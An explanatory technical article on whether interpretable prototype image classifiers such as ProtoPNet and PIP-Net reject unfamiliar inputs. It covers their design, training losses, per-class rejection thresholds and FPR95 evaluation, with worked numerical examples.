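# Do interpretable prototype networks abstain on unfamiliar inputs? Design, thresholds and test results

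## Prototype networks, unfamiliar inputs and the option not to answer

A prototype network is an image classifier that stores learned patterns, called prototypes, and scores each class by how closely parts of a new image resemble them. Developers usually display the prototypes as small patches cut from training images, and people can look at the matches to see why the network chose a class. The design also suggests a way for a classifier to abstain, or decline to answer, because an image with no parts that resemble any prototype provides no evidence for any class.

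It is unsettled whether prototype networks abstain reliably on unfamiliar inputs. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) introduced a prototype network of the same name that can abstain, and reported that it rejected most images from other datasets. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained PIP-Net on medical images and could not reproduce this result. Their models accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained.

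### Why an ordinary classifier always names a class

The last layer of an ordinary classifier produces one number per class, the class's score or logit. A function called softmax then usually turns the scores into shares. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

share of class j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

The softmax shares are all positive and sum to one, so they look like probabilities. Suppose a classifier covers only three birds, and a clear photograph of a sparrow scores 9 for sparrow, 6 for woodpecker and 5 for gull. Softmax turns these scores into 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. If a photograph of a car scores 4, 1 and 0, each score is five points lower, but the shares are the same because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Softmax has no share for "none of these", so even if the car scored zero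 for all three birds, each bird would still receive a third of the total.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly describes softmax as keeping the order of the scores but discarding their absolute size. The underlying premise is that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes, which *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls a closed-world assumption. This is harmless for a benchmark with a fixed list of classes, but it can do harm in a clinic, where someone may load the wrong kind of scan.

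The winning share can also be high when the input belongs to none of the classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average predicted probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential function used to compute the shares, which grows so fast that a small increase in one score can change the shares substantially. An even spread over the classes, which one would want for noise, is therefore uncommon.

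### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) in *This Looks Like That*, the starting point for most later work on prototype networks. They tested it mainly on a dataset of 200 bird species.

An image first passes through the backbone, a deep network that turns pixels into numerical features. Chen and colleagues built theirs from the convolutional layers of standard image classifiers, with two small layers added on top. It outputs a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell corresponds roughly to one patch of the image and holds 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. These numbers define a point in a space called the latent space, and a prototype is another point in the same space. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class, so 2,000 for the 200 bird species.

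For each prototype the network computes the squared distance d² to every one of the 49 cells and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that keeps the value finite when the match is perfect. The similarity is large for a close match and fades towards zero with distance. Leaving ε aside, a squared distance of 0.02 gives about 3.9, a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69, and a squared distance of 9 gives 0.11. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 values, which measures how strongly the prototype is present anywhere in the image. In one example from the paper, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow reached 3.954 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar-looking bird.

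The last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the 2,000 similarities. In one example from the paper, a red-bellied woodpecker's head had a similarity of 6.499 and its wing 4.392, before weighting, and both counted towards the correct class. The arithmetic is simple enough for a person to follow, and using prototypes lowered accuracy on cropped bird photographs by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same backbone without them.

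Training has three stages. The first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. One term in the training objective pulls at least one patch of every training image towards a prototype of its own class, and another pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the latent features of the nearest patch in any training image of the same class. Developers can then show a user the exact patch that each prototype encodes. The third stage adjusts the weights of the last layer. The weights linking a class to other classes' prototypes start out negative, and this stage shrinks most of them towards zero.

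Projection moves the prototypes, so it could in principle make the classifier less accurate. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the top two class scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a gap of at least about 14 points, which is large given that a very good match contributes six or seven. The theorem covers only images that the network already classifies correctly, so it does not apply to images that belong to no class.

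### From "this looks like that" to "I haven't seen this before"

Each prototype stands for a patch of the training data, similarity falls with distance, and a class score is a weighted sum of similarities. An image that resembles nothing in the training data should therefore get low scores for every class, which gives the network a basis for abstaining. A low score means that nothing in the image resembles that class's patches. The logits of an ordinary classifier have no such natural zero, so we can call the car's score of 4 in the earlier example high or low only by comparing it with the other scores.

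ProtoPNet always predicts a class because its class scores pass through softmax. If all 200 scores were near zero, softmax would turn them into shares of about half a percent each, and the largest would still be the prediction. At test time, PIP-Net leaves out softmax and calculates each class score by multiplying how strongly each prototype is present by a non-negative weight, then adding the results. Nauta and colleagues could therefore describe it as able to output "I haven't seen this before". *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on such models, lists abstention as the feature that sets PIP-Net apart.

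However, this argument assumes that the backbone places the patches of an unfamiliar image far from every prototype, which ProtoPNet's training objective does not require. Both distance terms apply only to training images, so they arrange birds relative to other birds but do not constrain where a car lands in the latent space. A car also has many chances to match by accident, since the network compares 49 patches with 2,000 prototypes, making 98,000 comparisons, and keeps the best match for each prototype. People cannot reliably predict these matches by eye, because prototypes can respond strongly to image parts that people find quite unlike them, as Elhadri and colleagues report. Only tests can show whether trained networks abstain on unfamiliar images.

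### Unfamiliar is different from ambiguous

An input is in-distribution if it is of the kind the model was trained on, and unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), if it is of another kind. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, defines a distribution as OOD when the regions that hold nearly all of its probability hold almost none of the training distribution's probability. It gives the example of a car shown to an animal classifier. A blurry photograph of a dog remains in-distribution for a classifier that has a dog class, because a correct answer still exists.

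Some unfamiliar inputs are closer to the training data than others. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near OOD images show new classes in much the same visual style as the training data, while far OOD images also look different. For a bird classifier, a new bird species is near OOD and a car is far OOD. The split does not always follow this definition. ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so much that almost any image resembles one of them, so Zhang and colleagues sort the foreign datasets by how well existing detectors handle them, and "far" then means easy to detect. A bird photograph given to a network for bone X-rays is far OOD by any standard, so a detector that accepts it has failed on an easy case.

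A classifier might also have reasons to abstain other than unfamiliarity. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea of letting a classifier abstain back to 1970 and distinguish two kinds of rejection. Ambiguity rejection applies when a familiar sort of input could plausibly belong to more than one class, such as a photograph of a sparrow whose markings fit two species, and novelty rejection applies when the input is too unlike anything in the training data.

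*Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) derives separate optimal rules for abstaining on ambiguous and novel inputs. For ambiguity, the classifier should abstain when the probability of the most likely class is too low. For novelty, it should abstain when the input is much more probable under the foreign distribution than under the training distribution, regardless of the class probabilities. An input can therefore deserve rejection even if its top class probability is close to one. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a familiar image can also get low confidence merely because its exact class is hard to determine.

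Prototype scores could in principle distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. In the three-bird classifier, a sparrow that might also be a woodpecker could score 6, 6 and 0, and a car 0, 0 and 0. After softmax, the top shares are 50% and 33%, which both look like ordinary doubt. The scores before softmax show strong evidence for two classes in the bird image and none for any class in the car image. The claim made for PIP-Net concerns unfamiliar images, and ambiguous but familiar ones are not discussed further.

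### Measuring rejection

A prototype network can abstain on unfamiliar inputs in two ways. In zero-score abstention, the network declines to answer because every class score is zero or nearly zero, and researchers test this by counting how often it happens. In threshold rejection, someone picks a cut-off using in-distribution data, and the system flags any input that scores below it. A network can fail completely at zero-score abstention and still do reasonably well with a threshold, since a threshold only requires unfamiliar images to score lower than familiar ones.

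The usual measure for threshold rejection is FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as in-distribution when the cut-off accepts 95% of the in-distribution inputs. For a bird classifier, one could lower the cut-off until it accepts 950 of 1,000 bird photographs not used in training, then test 1,000 photographs of cars against the same cut-off. If 200 of the car photographs pass, the FPR95 is 20%. A perfect detector would score 0%.

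The chance level for FPR95 is 95%, not the 50% many readers would expect. A detector that ignores the image and accepts 95% of inputs at random will accept 95% of the birds, as the metric requires, and also 95% of the cars. An FPR95 of 65% is therefore 30 points better than chance, but it still means that the detector accepts about two in three unfamiliar images.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The noise experiment of Hendrycks and Gimpel shows why a ranking measure is useful. The digit classifier assigned noise an average probability of 91%, but real digits tended to get even more, so the top softmax probability separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. An ordinary classifier with a threshold is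 therefore a serious alternative to any prototype network. The same method did much worse when the OOD data was close to the training data. Its AUROC was only 0.61 for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on blog posts.

A good AUROC does not guarantee a good FPR95. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that injects faults into a simulated moon lander, two pairings of a detector with a fault had AUROCs of 0.919 and 0.927 but FPR95s of 51% and 17%. *OOD-RL-Bench* and *OpenOOD v1.5* reverse the definition above by counting the abnormal input as the positive case, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the cut-off catches 95% of the abnormal ones. FPR95s from the two conventions are not comparable, even though random guessing scores about 95% under both. AUROC is the same under either convention.

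## How PIP-Net is designed to abstain

PIP-Net abstains when every class score is zero or close to zero. Nauta and colleagues made several design choices so that an image with no matching parts would score zero, but other choices make zero hard to reach, mainly because every image patch has to match some prototype.

### From patches to class scores

The backbone first turns the image into a grid of patches. Nauta and colleagues used the standard backbones ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-tiny, which normally output a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 pixel image. They changed the step size of the last layers to get a grid of 28 by 28 (784 patches) for ResNet50 and 26 by 26 (676 patches) for ConvNeXt-tiny. Each patch has one number per prototype, and there are 2,048 prototypes for ResNet50 and 768 for ConvNeXt-tiny. A prototype is one of the backbone's output channels, whereas in ProtoPNet it is a point in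 the latent space. People interpret a prototype by viewing the training patches on which its channel is highest.

PIP-Net then applies a softmax across the prototypes at each patch, which turns the responses into match scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Nauta and colleagues interpret each score as the probability that the patch belongs to that prototype. Ideally, one prototype scores 1 and all others score 0.

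For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest match found at any patch, called the presence score. In an example from the paper, an image has presence scores of 0.9, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0 for six prototypes, so the first, fifth and sixth are substantially present. Presence scores can add up to more than 1 because different patches can match different prototypes.

The last layer adds up the weighted presence scores for each class. Its weights cannot be negative, and training drives most of them to zero. In the ConvNeXt version for 200 bird species, 99.3% of the weights were zero, and 495 of the 768 prototypes kept a nonzero weight for at least one species. A single prediction involved about ten prototypes on average, four of them for the predicted species. Nauta and colleagues compare this layer to a scoring sheet, on which each part found in the image adds points to a class. They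 leave the totals unchanged at test time, so an image can score highly for several classes or for none.

PIP-Net does not count very weak matches. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), who trained it on chest X-rays using its public code, report in *MedicalPatchNet* that the network sets weak presence scores to zero at test time. Otherwise, hundreds of tiny matches could add up to a noticeable score.

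### Keeping zero at zero during training

Training has two stages. The first lasts 10 passes through the training images and uses no class labels. The network receives two altered versions of each image, and the alignment loss falls when the network assigns corresponding patches to the same prototype. This loss reaches zero only if both versions of a patch are assigned entirely to the same prototype, so it favours firm assignments as well as consistent ones.

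The network could satisfy the alignment loss by assigning every patch of every image to a single prototype. The tanh loss prevents this by penalising prototypes that are absent from a whole batch of training images. It sums each prototype's presence scores over the batch and applies tanh, which levels off at 1, so a prototype for a rare part satisfies the loss almost as well as one for a common feature such as the sky. The *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (2023) gives the batch sizes as 128 in the first stage and 64 in the second.

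The second stage adds class labels and trains the whole network for another 60 passes. The standard classification loss works on shares that sum to one, so Nauta and colleagues apply a softmax to the class scores during this stage only. Softmax is sensitive to the size of the scores. In their example, scores of 0.12, 0.65 and 0.21 become fairly even shares of 26%, 45% and 29%. Scores ten times as large give the second class 98.3%, so training does little to remove irrelevant weights from the other two classes.

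The usual remedy is to normalise the scores first, but the standard methods interfere with abstention. Batch normalisation and instance normalisation shift the values, so a prototype that is absent no longer has a score of zero. L2 normalisation, which divides a list of numbers by its overall length, keeps zeros at zero but can enlarge numbers that are nearly zero. An image with only faint traces of the prototypes, with presence scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, would end up with scores of 0.89, 0.45 and 0, the same as an image with much clearer matches and presence scores of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.

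Nauta and colleagues also objected that L2 normalisation would make each presence score depend on all the others. They cite earlier work in which a guitar partly covering a monkey made an ordinary network classify the monkey as a human. To avoid such effects, they wanted the score for each part of an image not to depend on the other parts.

Their solution is to transform each class score before the training softmax:

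training output = log((pw)² + 1)

Here p is the presence scores, w is the weights of a class, and pw is the resulting class score. A class score of zero gives log(1), which is zero. The logarithm also compresses large scores, so training benefits more from shrinking unnecessary weights than from enlarging useful ones. Since the exponential in softmax cancels the logarithm, the share of a class during training is its squared score plus one, divided by the sum of that quantity over all classes. For the scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, the second class now gets 85% instead of 98.3%, so there is still an incentive during training to reduce the other two.

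At test time PIP-Net uses pw directly, without the transformation. This doesn't change the order of the classes, because the transformation always gives a higher score a higher output.

### A worked example

Suppose a small PIP-Net has three bird classes and five prototypes. One prototype responds to plain background and has no weight for any class. The table shows presence scores for one photograph of a sparrow and two of cars.

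| Prototype | Class and weight | Sparrow | Car with no match | Car with a stray match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaked head | Sparrow, 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown wing | Sparrow, 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Red crown | Woodpecker, 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Yellow bill | Gull, 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain background | None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Sparrow score** | | **15.4** | **0** | **0** |
| **Woodpecker score** | | **0** | **0** | **3.6** |
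| **Gull score** | | **0** | **0** | **0** |

The sparrow's head contributes 0.9 × 10 and its wing 0.8 × 8, for a total of 15.4. In the middle column, every patch of the car matches the background prototype, which has no weight. All three classes therefore score zero and the network abstains, as Nauta and colleagues intend it to do on unfamiliar images.

In the last column, one patch showing a red tail light has a match of 0.3 with the woodpecker's crown and 0.7 with the background, so the woodpecker score is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. A cut-off between 3.6 and the sparrow's 15.4 would still reject the car. Without a cut-off, the network would classify the car as a woodpecker because the score is above zero.

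### How large weights amplify weak matches

The weights in this example are realistic. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) reports average weights of 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay in a PIP-Net trained on the 200 bird species. At these weights, a presence score of 0.1 adds 1.4 points to the blue jay's score or 0.9 to the green jay's, and a presence score of 0.3 adds 4.2 or 2.6.

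Saralajew and colleagues conclude that PIP-Net overemphasises small similarities. In one of their examples, it classified a fish crow as a common raven. The strongest match, with a feather-pattern prototype, correctly supported the crow, but a weaker match with a hooked-beak prototype had a larger weight and decided the classification. If a weak match can override a stronger one on a familiar bird, it can also decide the class of an unfamiliar input such as a car, which may have no stronger match.

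The training formula may explain why the weights are so large, although neither group of researchers makes this argument. If there are 200 classes and every wrong one scores zero, the correct class must score about 14 to reach a 50% share and about 42 to reach 90%. Presence scores cannot exceed 1, and only about four prototypes contribute to the predicted class, so their weights must be around ten to reach 90%. This is close to the averages for the two jays.

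Limiting the weights to fix this problem can greatly reduce accuracy. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a version in which the weights of each class had to sum to one, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 28.6% on birds and from 92.0% to 69.5% on a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds. The uneven weights also make the same score mean different things for different classes, which matters for setting cut-offs.

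### Every patch has to match something

PIP-Net doesn't apply softmax to the class scores at test time, but it does apply it one step earlier, at each patch. Softmax depends only on the differences between a patch's responses, as it does with an ordinary classifier's scores. A patch with weak responses can therefore still be scored as a nearly perfect match for one prototype.

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) calls this property "conservation of probability mass". The paper uses it to calculate which matches are enough to guarantee a prediction, because the more of a patch's probability goes to known prototypes, the less remains for any other. The paper does not apply the property to abstention, but it implies that the probabilities for a patch of a car must sum to one across a bird classifier's prototypes, however little the patch resembles any of them.

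A foreign image can still score zero if its patches match only prototypes without class weights, as in the middle column of the table. It can also score zero if each patch divides its total among so many prototypes that every match falls below the cutoff under which the network ignores it. If that cutoff is 0.1, the value Nauta and colleagues use to count the prototypes in an explanation, each patch would need to divide its total among at least ten prototypes. On familiar images, the alignment loss trains the network to concentrate each patch's total instead of spreading it.

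The number of prototypes with no class weight varies widely between models. The ConvNeXt version for birds has 273 out of 768, and the version for cats and dogs has 596. *PIPNet3D* (2024), which adapts PIP-Net to brain scans for detecting Alzheimer's disease, started with 512 prototypes and kept at most 11. As a rough illustration, suppose that ten patches each matched one prototype at random. The chance that none of them would match a weighted prototype is about 0.003% for the bird model, 8% for the cat and dog model and 80% for the brain scan model.

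Real patches do not match prototypes at random, so these figures are not predictions. The tanh loss encourages every prototype to appear somewhere in the training images, and prototypes without class weights probably respond to things that many classes share, such as sky or foliage. The sky above a car may well match one of these prototypes, but nothing in the design makes the car's headlights match one too.

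The patch-level softmax also limits the independence that Nauta and colleagues wanted. It makes the prototypes' presence scores at each patch add up to a fixed total, although it does not make scores from different patches affect one another. Wienholt and colleagues therefore describe the prototypes as competing at each location.

ProtoPNet has no such constraint, because its similarities depend on distance and a patch can be far from all 2,000 prototypes at once. Mathematical guarantees for distance-based networks therefore do not automatically cover PIP-Net. Saralajew and colleagues note this difference in similarity, but still call PIP-Net's published results on unfamiliar images remarkable. The forced assignment of patches makes abstention difficult, but does not mean it must fail.

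### One match among hundreds of patches

A presence score is the maximum over all patches, so a single accidental match has the same effect as one that covers half the image. Wienholt and colleagues criticise ProtoPNet for using a maximum because it makes predictions highly sensitive to one best-matching location. PIP-Net takes the same maximum over a much finer grid.

Suppose each patch of a foreign image has a 0.1% chance of strongly matching a weighted prototype, independently of the other patches. The chance of at least one such match is about 5% with ProtoPNet's 49 patches, 49% with 676 patches and 54% with 784. The true increase would be smaller, because neighbouring patches show overlapping parts of the image and tend to match the same prototypes. Still, a finer grid makes a stray match more likely on an unfamiliar image, and no published test seems to have measured the size of this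 effect.

Taking the maximum helps on familiar images because the network can recognise a small bird in the corner of a photograph, where an average over all patches would dilute the evidence. But the maximum does not reflect how much of the image matched, so a car with one patch that resembles a red crown can get the same woodpecker score as a woodpecker whose crown is the only visible part.

### Unfamiliar parts cannot lower a score

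Because no weight is negative, each prototype in an image either adds to a class score or leaves it unchanged. This is an advantage on familiar images, where a guitar in front of a monkey should not count against the monkey. But it also means that in an unfamiliar image of a car, the wheels, windows and number plate cannot cancel the points from the red tail light. A foreign object can reduce a score only indirectly, by covering a familiar part or by changing the features that the backbone computes nearby.

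Saralajew and colleagues propose a classifier that also counts the absence of a part as evidence. For example, the lack of a cardinal's broad beak helps identify the similar-looking vermilion flycatcher. With the same backbone as PIP-Net, this classifier reached 87.8% accuracy on birds, compared with PIP-Net's 84.3%. However, it would not support zero-score abstention. Under its formula, an image in which the network detects no parts, as might happen with a photo of a car, still gets a positive score for any class that relies on absent parts.

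Using only positive evidence causes a different problem when a class is defined by an absence, such as the absence of disease. A healthy brain scan must score above zero for the healthy class, because a score of zero would mean that the network had not recognised the scan. *PIPNet3D* suggests that this requirement may explain why some of its prototypes for healthy brains were incoherent. Those prototypes have to respond to ordinary tissue rather than to a distinctive sign of disease. Such broad patterns would probably match unfamiliar images more easily, although *PIPNet3D* does not claim this.

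### What training leaves out

As in ProtoPNet, all the losses use only training images, so they never penalise PIP-Net for giving a foreign image a high score. The formula log((pw)² + 1) keeps a class score of zero at zero, but it does not make foreign images score zero.

Nauta and colleagues mention that the first stage of training could include extra unlabelled images, but they leave this for future work. Including foreign images, such as cars, might help PIP-Net abstain. The alignment and tanh losses could produce separate prototypes for wheels and headlights, which the second stage would be unlikely to connect to any bird. Unfamiliar patches would then activate these prototypes instead of those connected to birds. This extension is speculative, and it would help only with the kinds of foreign images included in training.

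A score of zero can also result from failed training rather than an unfamiliar image. In the chest X-ray experiment, Wienholt and colleagues trained PIP-Net to detect 14 findings, several of which can occur in the same image. It made meaningful predictions for only two, and the outputs for the other 12 collapsed. They suspect that the training procedure, which assumes one correct class per image, combined badly with the pressure to remove weights. Once a class loses its links to the prototypes, it can hardly recover them. The training formula supports this, since its slope is zero at a class score of zero, so an image that gives a class no points provides no signal to restore its weights. A network in this state would give low scores to familiar X-rays, and a user could mistake this for deliberate abstention.

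### Prototypes that mix several concepts

There is more reason to expect PIP-Net to abstain if each prototype responds to one recognisable thing. A prototype for red crowns should rarely match part of a car, but it will match many cars if it responds to anything red. Nauta and colleagues measured this consistency by checking whether the ten image patches that best matched each prototype showed the same body part. The average agreement on bird test images was 93% with ConvNeXt and 65% with ResNet50.

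Nauta and colleagues suggest that some prototypes with low agreement represent a colour or a general concept rather than a body part, such as "anything bright blue", human skin or tree leaves. Their measurement covers only prototypes that carry a class weight, so these prototypes can affect class scores. If a bright blue prototype contributes to the score of a blue bird, a bright blue car could correctly match it and raise that score, making PIP-Net less likely to abstain.

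Other prototypes combine features that people consider unrelated. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, call a PIP-Net prototype inconsistent if its best-matching patches form at least two separate groups that show different visual features. One example combines a bird's head with its wing, and another combines throats and heads of different colours. Their automatic method groups similar patches and flags the prototypes whose groups differ most.

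Michalski and colleagues then showed people the ten most suspect prototypes from each of three datasets, using 18 participants per dataset. The participants judged 91.7% of these prototypes inconsistent for birds, 86.1% for cars and 70.6% for cats and dogs. These percentages do not apply to PIP-Net's prototypes in general, because the study selected the worst cases. The results confirm that prototypes can mix concepts even with ConvNeXt, the backbone with the higher agreement in the original tests.

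A patch from an unfamiliar image can match a prototype with two meanings in two ways, so mixed prototypes should make stray matches more likely. Michalski and colleagues' method, YoursProtoP, separates the meanings by copying the mixed prototype and retraining the two copies on different groups of patches. For ten selected bird prototypes, average agreement on body parts rose from 84% to 90%, while the model's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. They evaluated the change on familiar images, so its effect on abstention is unknown.

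Even a consistent prototype can represent something other than what its users intended. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) compared PIP-Net's prototypes with abnormalities that experts had marked in mammograms. In one training run, only 16 of the 48 prototypes in use corresponded to marked abnormalities. The other 32 could still add to the score for a diagnosis, and an unfamiliar image could match them without containing anything like a tumour.

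## How the cut-off for rejecting an input is set

Nauta and colleagues obtained the published OOD figures for PIP-Net by threshold rejection, with a separate cut-off for each class. The figures therefore do not measure zero-score abstention, which is what PIP-Net's best-known claim, "I haven't seen this before", refers to. Nauta and colleagues show example pictures of zero-score abstention but do not report a count.

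### Two tests that can disagree

Suppose every bird scores at least 8 for its species and every car scores between 1 and 5 for some species. A cut-off of 8 rejects all the cars, so the FPR95 is 0%. Without the cut-off, the network never abstains, because no car scores zero for every species.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose 90% of cars score zero for every class, but so do 6% of birds, perhaps because the birds are in deep shade. To accept 95% of the birds, the cut-off must be zero, which also accepts every car. The FPR95 is then 100%, even though the network abstains on the 90% of cars that score zero.

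Zero-score abstention also depends on a cut-off. PIP-Net ignores presence scores below 0.1, a value Nauta and colleagues give in their supplement. This cut-off is the same for every prototype, whereas the 95% cut-offs depend on each class's scores.

Nauta and colleagues do not give a number for "near-zero". In their supplement, a PIP-Net trained on cats and dogs gave low scores to an image of a water buffalo, which they consider reasonable because the buffalo looks a little like a black dog. Without a cut-off, the network would still label it as a cat or dog breed.

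An optional bias term, a constant added to a class score, can rule out zero scores. The documentation for the PIP-Net code suggests adding one for two-class tasks in which one class means that something is absent, so that the network doesn't need to find evidence for the absence. It warns that this could weaken the network's OOD abilities. An image with no matches would get a score equal to the bias instead of zero. Threshold rejection would be affected less, because the bias raises a class's scores on familiar images, and therefore its cut-off, by the same amount.

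### The procedure with twenty scores

Each class has its own cut-off, based on the familiar images that the network assigns to that class. The cut-off is the score that 95% of those images reach or exceed. An unfamiliar image has no correct class, so its highest class score is compared with the cut-off for that class.

Here are twenty made-up scores for photographs that a network classifies as sparrows, in ascending order:

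2.1, 6.4, 7.0, 7.8, 8.3, 8.9, 9.4, 9.9, 10.3, 10.8, 11.2, 11.7, 12.1, 12.6, 13.0, 13.5, 14.1, 14.8, 15.4, 16.2

Accepting 95% means accepting 19 of the 20, so the cut-off is 6.4 and the network rejects only the sparrow that scored 2.1. Now suppose that ten photographs of cars also get their highest score for sparrow:

0.9, 1.2, 1.8, 2.5, 2.7, 3.6, 4.4, 5.0, 6.9, 9.2

Two of the ten inputs score above 6.4, so the FPR95 for this class is 20%. None of them scores zero, so the zero-score abstention rate is 0%.

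The log-transformed scores from training would give the same result as the plain class scores, since they are in the same order.

### What the released code does

After training, the evaluation routine in *main.py*, the script that trains and tests PIPNet, computes a cut-off for each class at the 95% level from the test images of the training dataset. It then applies these cut-offs to the same test images and reports the accepted share as the true positive rate. Finally, it applies them to the test images of the other datasets (birds, cars or pets) and reports the accepted share as the false positive rate.

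The check on the true positive rate is therefore circular, because cut-offs chosen to accept 95% of a set of images will accept about 95% of those same images. This is a smaller fault than training on test images, because the network did not learn from these photographs and the foreign images were not used to set the cut-offs. The false positive rate is a real measurement, but the true positive rate at the same cut-offs may not be 95% on new images of the known classes.

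Before this evaluation, the script also removes a prototype from the scoring, by setting all its class weights to zero, if none of its best-matching training patches has a match above 0.1. *PIPNet3D* applies the same rule to brain scans. The rule should help with abstention, because a prototype that no training image activates could still respond to something in an unfamiliar image and add points to a class. It doesn't address prototypes that match both a bird and a car.

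### How few images set each cut-off

The standard test sets contain 5,794 photographs of birds (about 29 per species), 8,041 of cars (about 41 per model) and 3,669 of cats and dogs (about 99 per breed). Only the lowest few scores in each class affect the cut-off. For a bird species with 29 images, accepting at least 95% means rejecting at most one, so the cut-off can be no higher than the second-lowest score.

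In the sparrow example, suppose the photograph that scored 6.4 had shown a bird half hidden by leaves and scored 3.0. That one photograph would lower the cut-off to 3.0 and let five of the ten cars pass instead of two, raising the FPR95 from 20% to 50%.

The share of new familiar images that fall below such a cut-off varies by chance. If the cut-off is the k-th lowest of n scores, and the familiar images are random draws from the same source, this share follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, and averages k/(n + 1). The table applies this to a class of average size in each dataset, using the highest cut-off that accepts at least 95% of the test images.

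| Dataset | Classes | Test images per class | Rejected per class | Average acceptance of new images | Range covering 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 29 | 1 | 93.3% | 85% to 99% |
| Cars | 196 | 41 | 2 | 92.9% | 85% to 98% |
| Cats and dogs | 37 | 99 | 4 | 95.0% | 91% to 98% |

A nominal 95% cut-off for a bird species could thus easily reject one in seven genuine photographs of that species, or almost none. Checking the cut-offs on the images that set them also overstates the pass rate. For birds, 28 out of 29 of those images (96.6%) would pass, compared with an average of 93.3% of new photographs. Since the cut-offs are a little too high on average, the reported FPR95s for birds and cars are probably a little too low.

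Errors for individual classes partly cancel out when foreign images spread over many predicted classes. But if most cars resemble the same three or four bird species to the network, most of the result depends on three or four cut-offs, each set by one or two photographs.

### One cut-off per class or one for all

A single cut-off for all classes would be far more stable. If it were set using all 5,794 bird photographs, its acceptance rate on new birds would fall between about 94.5% and 95.5% in 90% of cases. A single cut-off is also the usual way to calculate FPR95. The Python library `detectors`, for instance, uses one at which the true positive rate reaches 95%.

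The argument for separate cut-offs is that the same score can be stronger evidence for one class than for another. Matuszewski and Sintorn (2022) found this when they examined the distributions of raw network outputs in *Interpreting deep learning output for out-of-distribution detection*. It is especially likely in PIP-Net because the weights are uneven across classes. For example, a green jay whose head and wing are partly visible, with presence scores of 0.6 each and an average weight of 8.7, scores about 10.4. A car that weakly matches two blue jay prototypes, with presence scores of 0.4 each and a weight of 14.1, scores about 11.3. A shared cut-off of 11 would accept the car and reject the bird, while cut-offs of 15 for blue jays and 9 for green jays would get both right.

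A single cut-off for all classes could also accept 95% of all birds while rejecting most photographs of a few species with small weights. Class-specific cut-offs aim to accept 95% of the images in every class, but their FPR95s are not strictly comparable with those of detectors that use a single cut-off. They also do not produce the single ranking of images needed to calculate an AUROC.

A compromise would be to divide each score by the median score of its predicted class, then use one cut-off for all classes. Twenty-nine images give a much steadier estimate of a median than of the lowest 5%. Dividing by the median would correct for differences between classes in the scale of their scores, but not in the shape of their distributions.

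### Choosing a level other than 95%

The 95% level is a convention, and whoever deploys a network can choose another. A stricter cut-off rejects more unfamiliar images but also more familiar ones. In the sparrow example, accepting only 90% of sparrows raises the cut-off to 7.0, and the network then accepts one car instead of two. Rejecting the last car, which scored 9.2, requires raising the cut-off to 9.4, and the network then also rejects six of the twenty sparrows.

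A stricter level helps less when the two sets of scores overlap more. Baniecki and Biecek report a 65% acceptance rate, which held even under "more favorable thresholds" than 95%.

### What an FPR95 means in use

The FPR95 describes what happens to foreign images but not how often they turn up. If a share q of all inputs is foreign, and the network accepts a share F of foreign inputs and 95% of familiar ones, then

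foreign share of accepted inputs = qF / (qF + 0.95(1 − q))

The table shows what this means for 10,000 inputs. An FPR95 of 65% is close to what Baniecki and Biecek found, and 10% would be a good result.

| Foreign inputs | FPR95 | Foreign inputs accepted | Foreign share of accepted inputs | Familiar inputs rejected | Foreign share of rejected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (100) | 10% | 10 | 0.1% | 495 | 15% |
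| 1% (100) | 65% | 65 | 0.7% | 495 | 7% |
| 30% (3,000) | 10% | 300 | 4.3% | 350 | 89% |
| 30% (3,000) | 65% | 1,950 | 22.7% | 350 | 75% |

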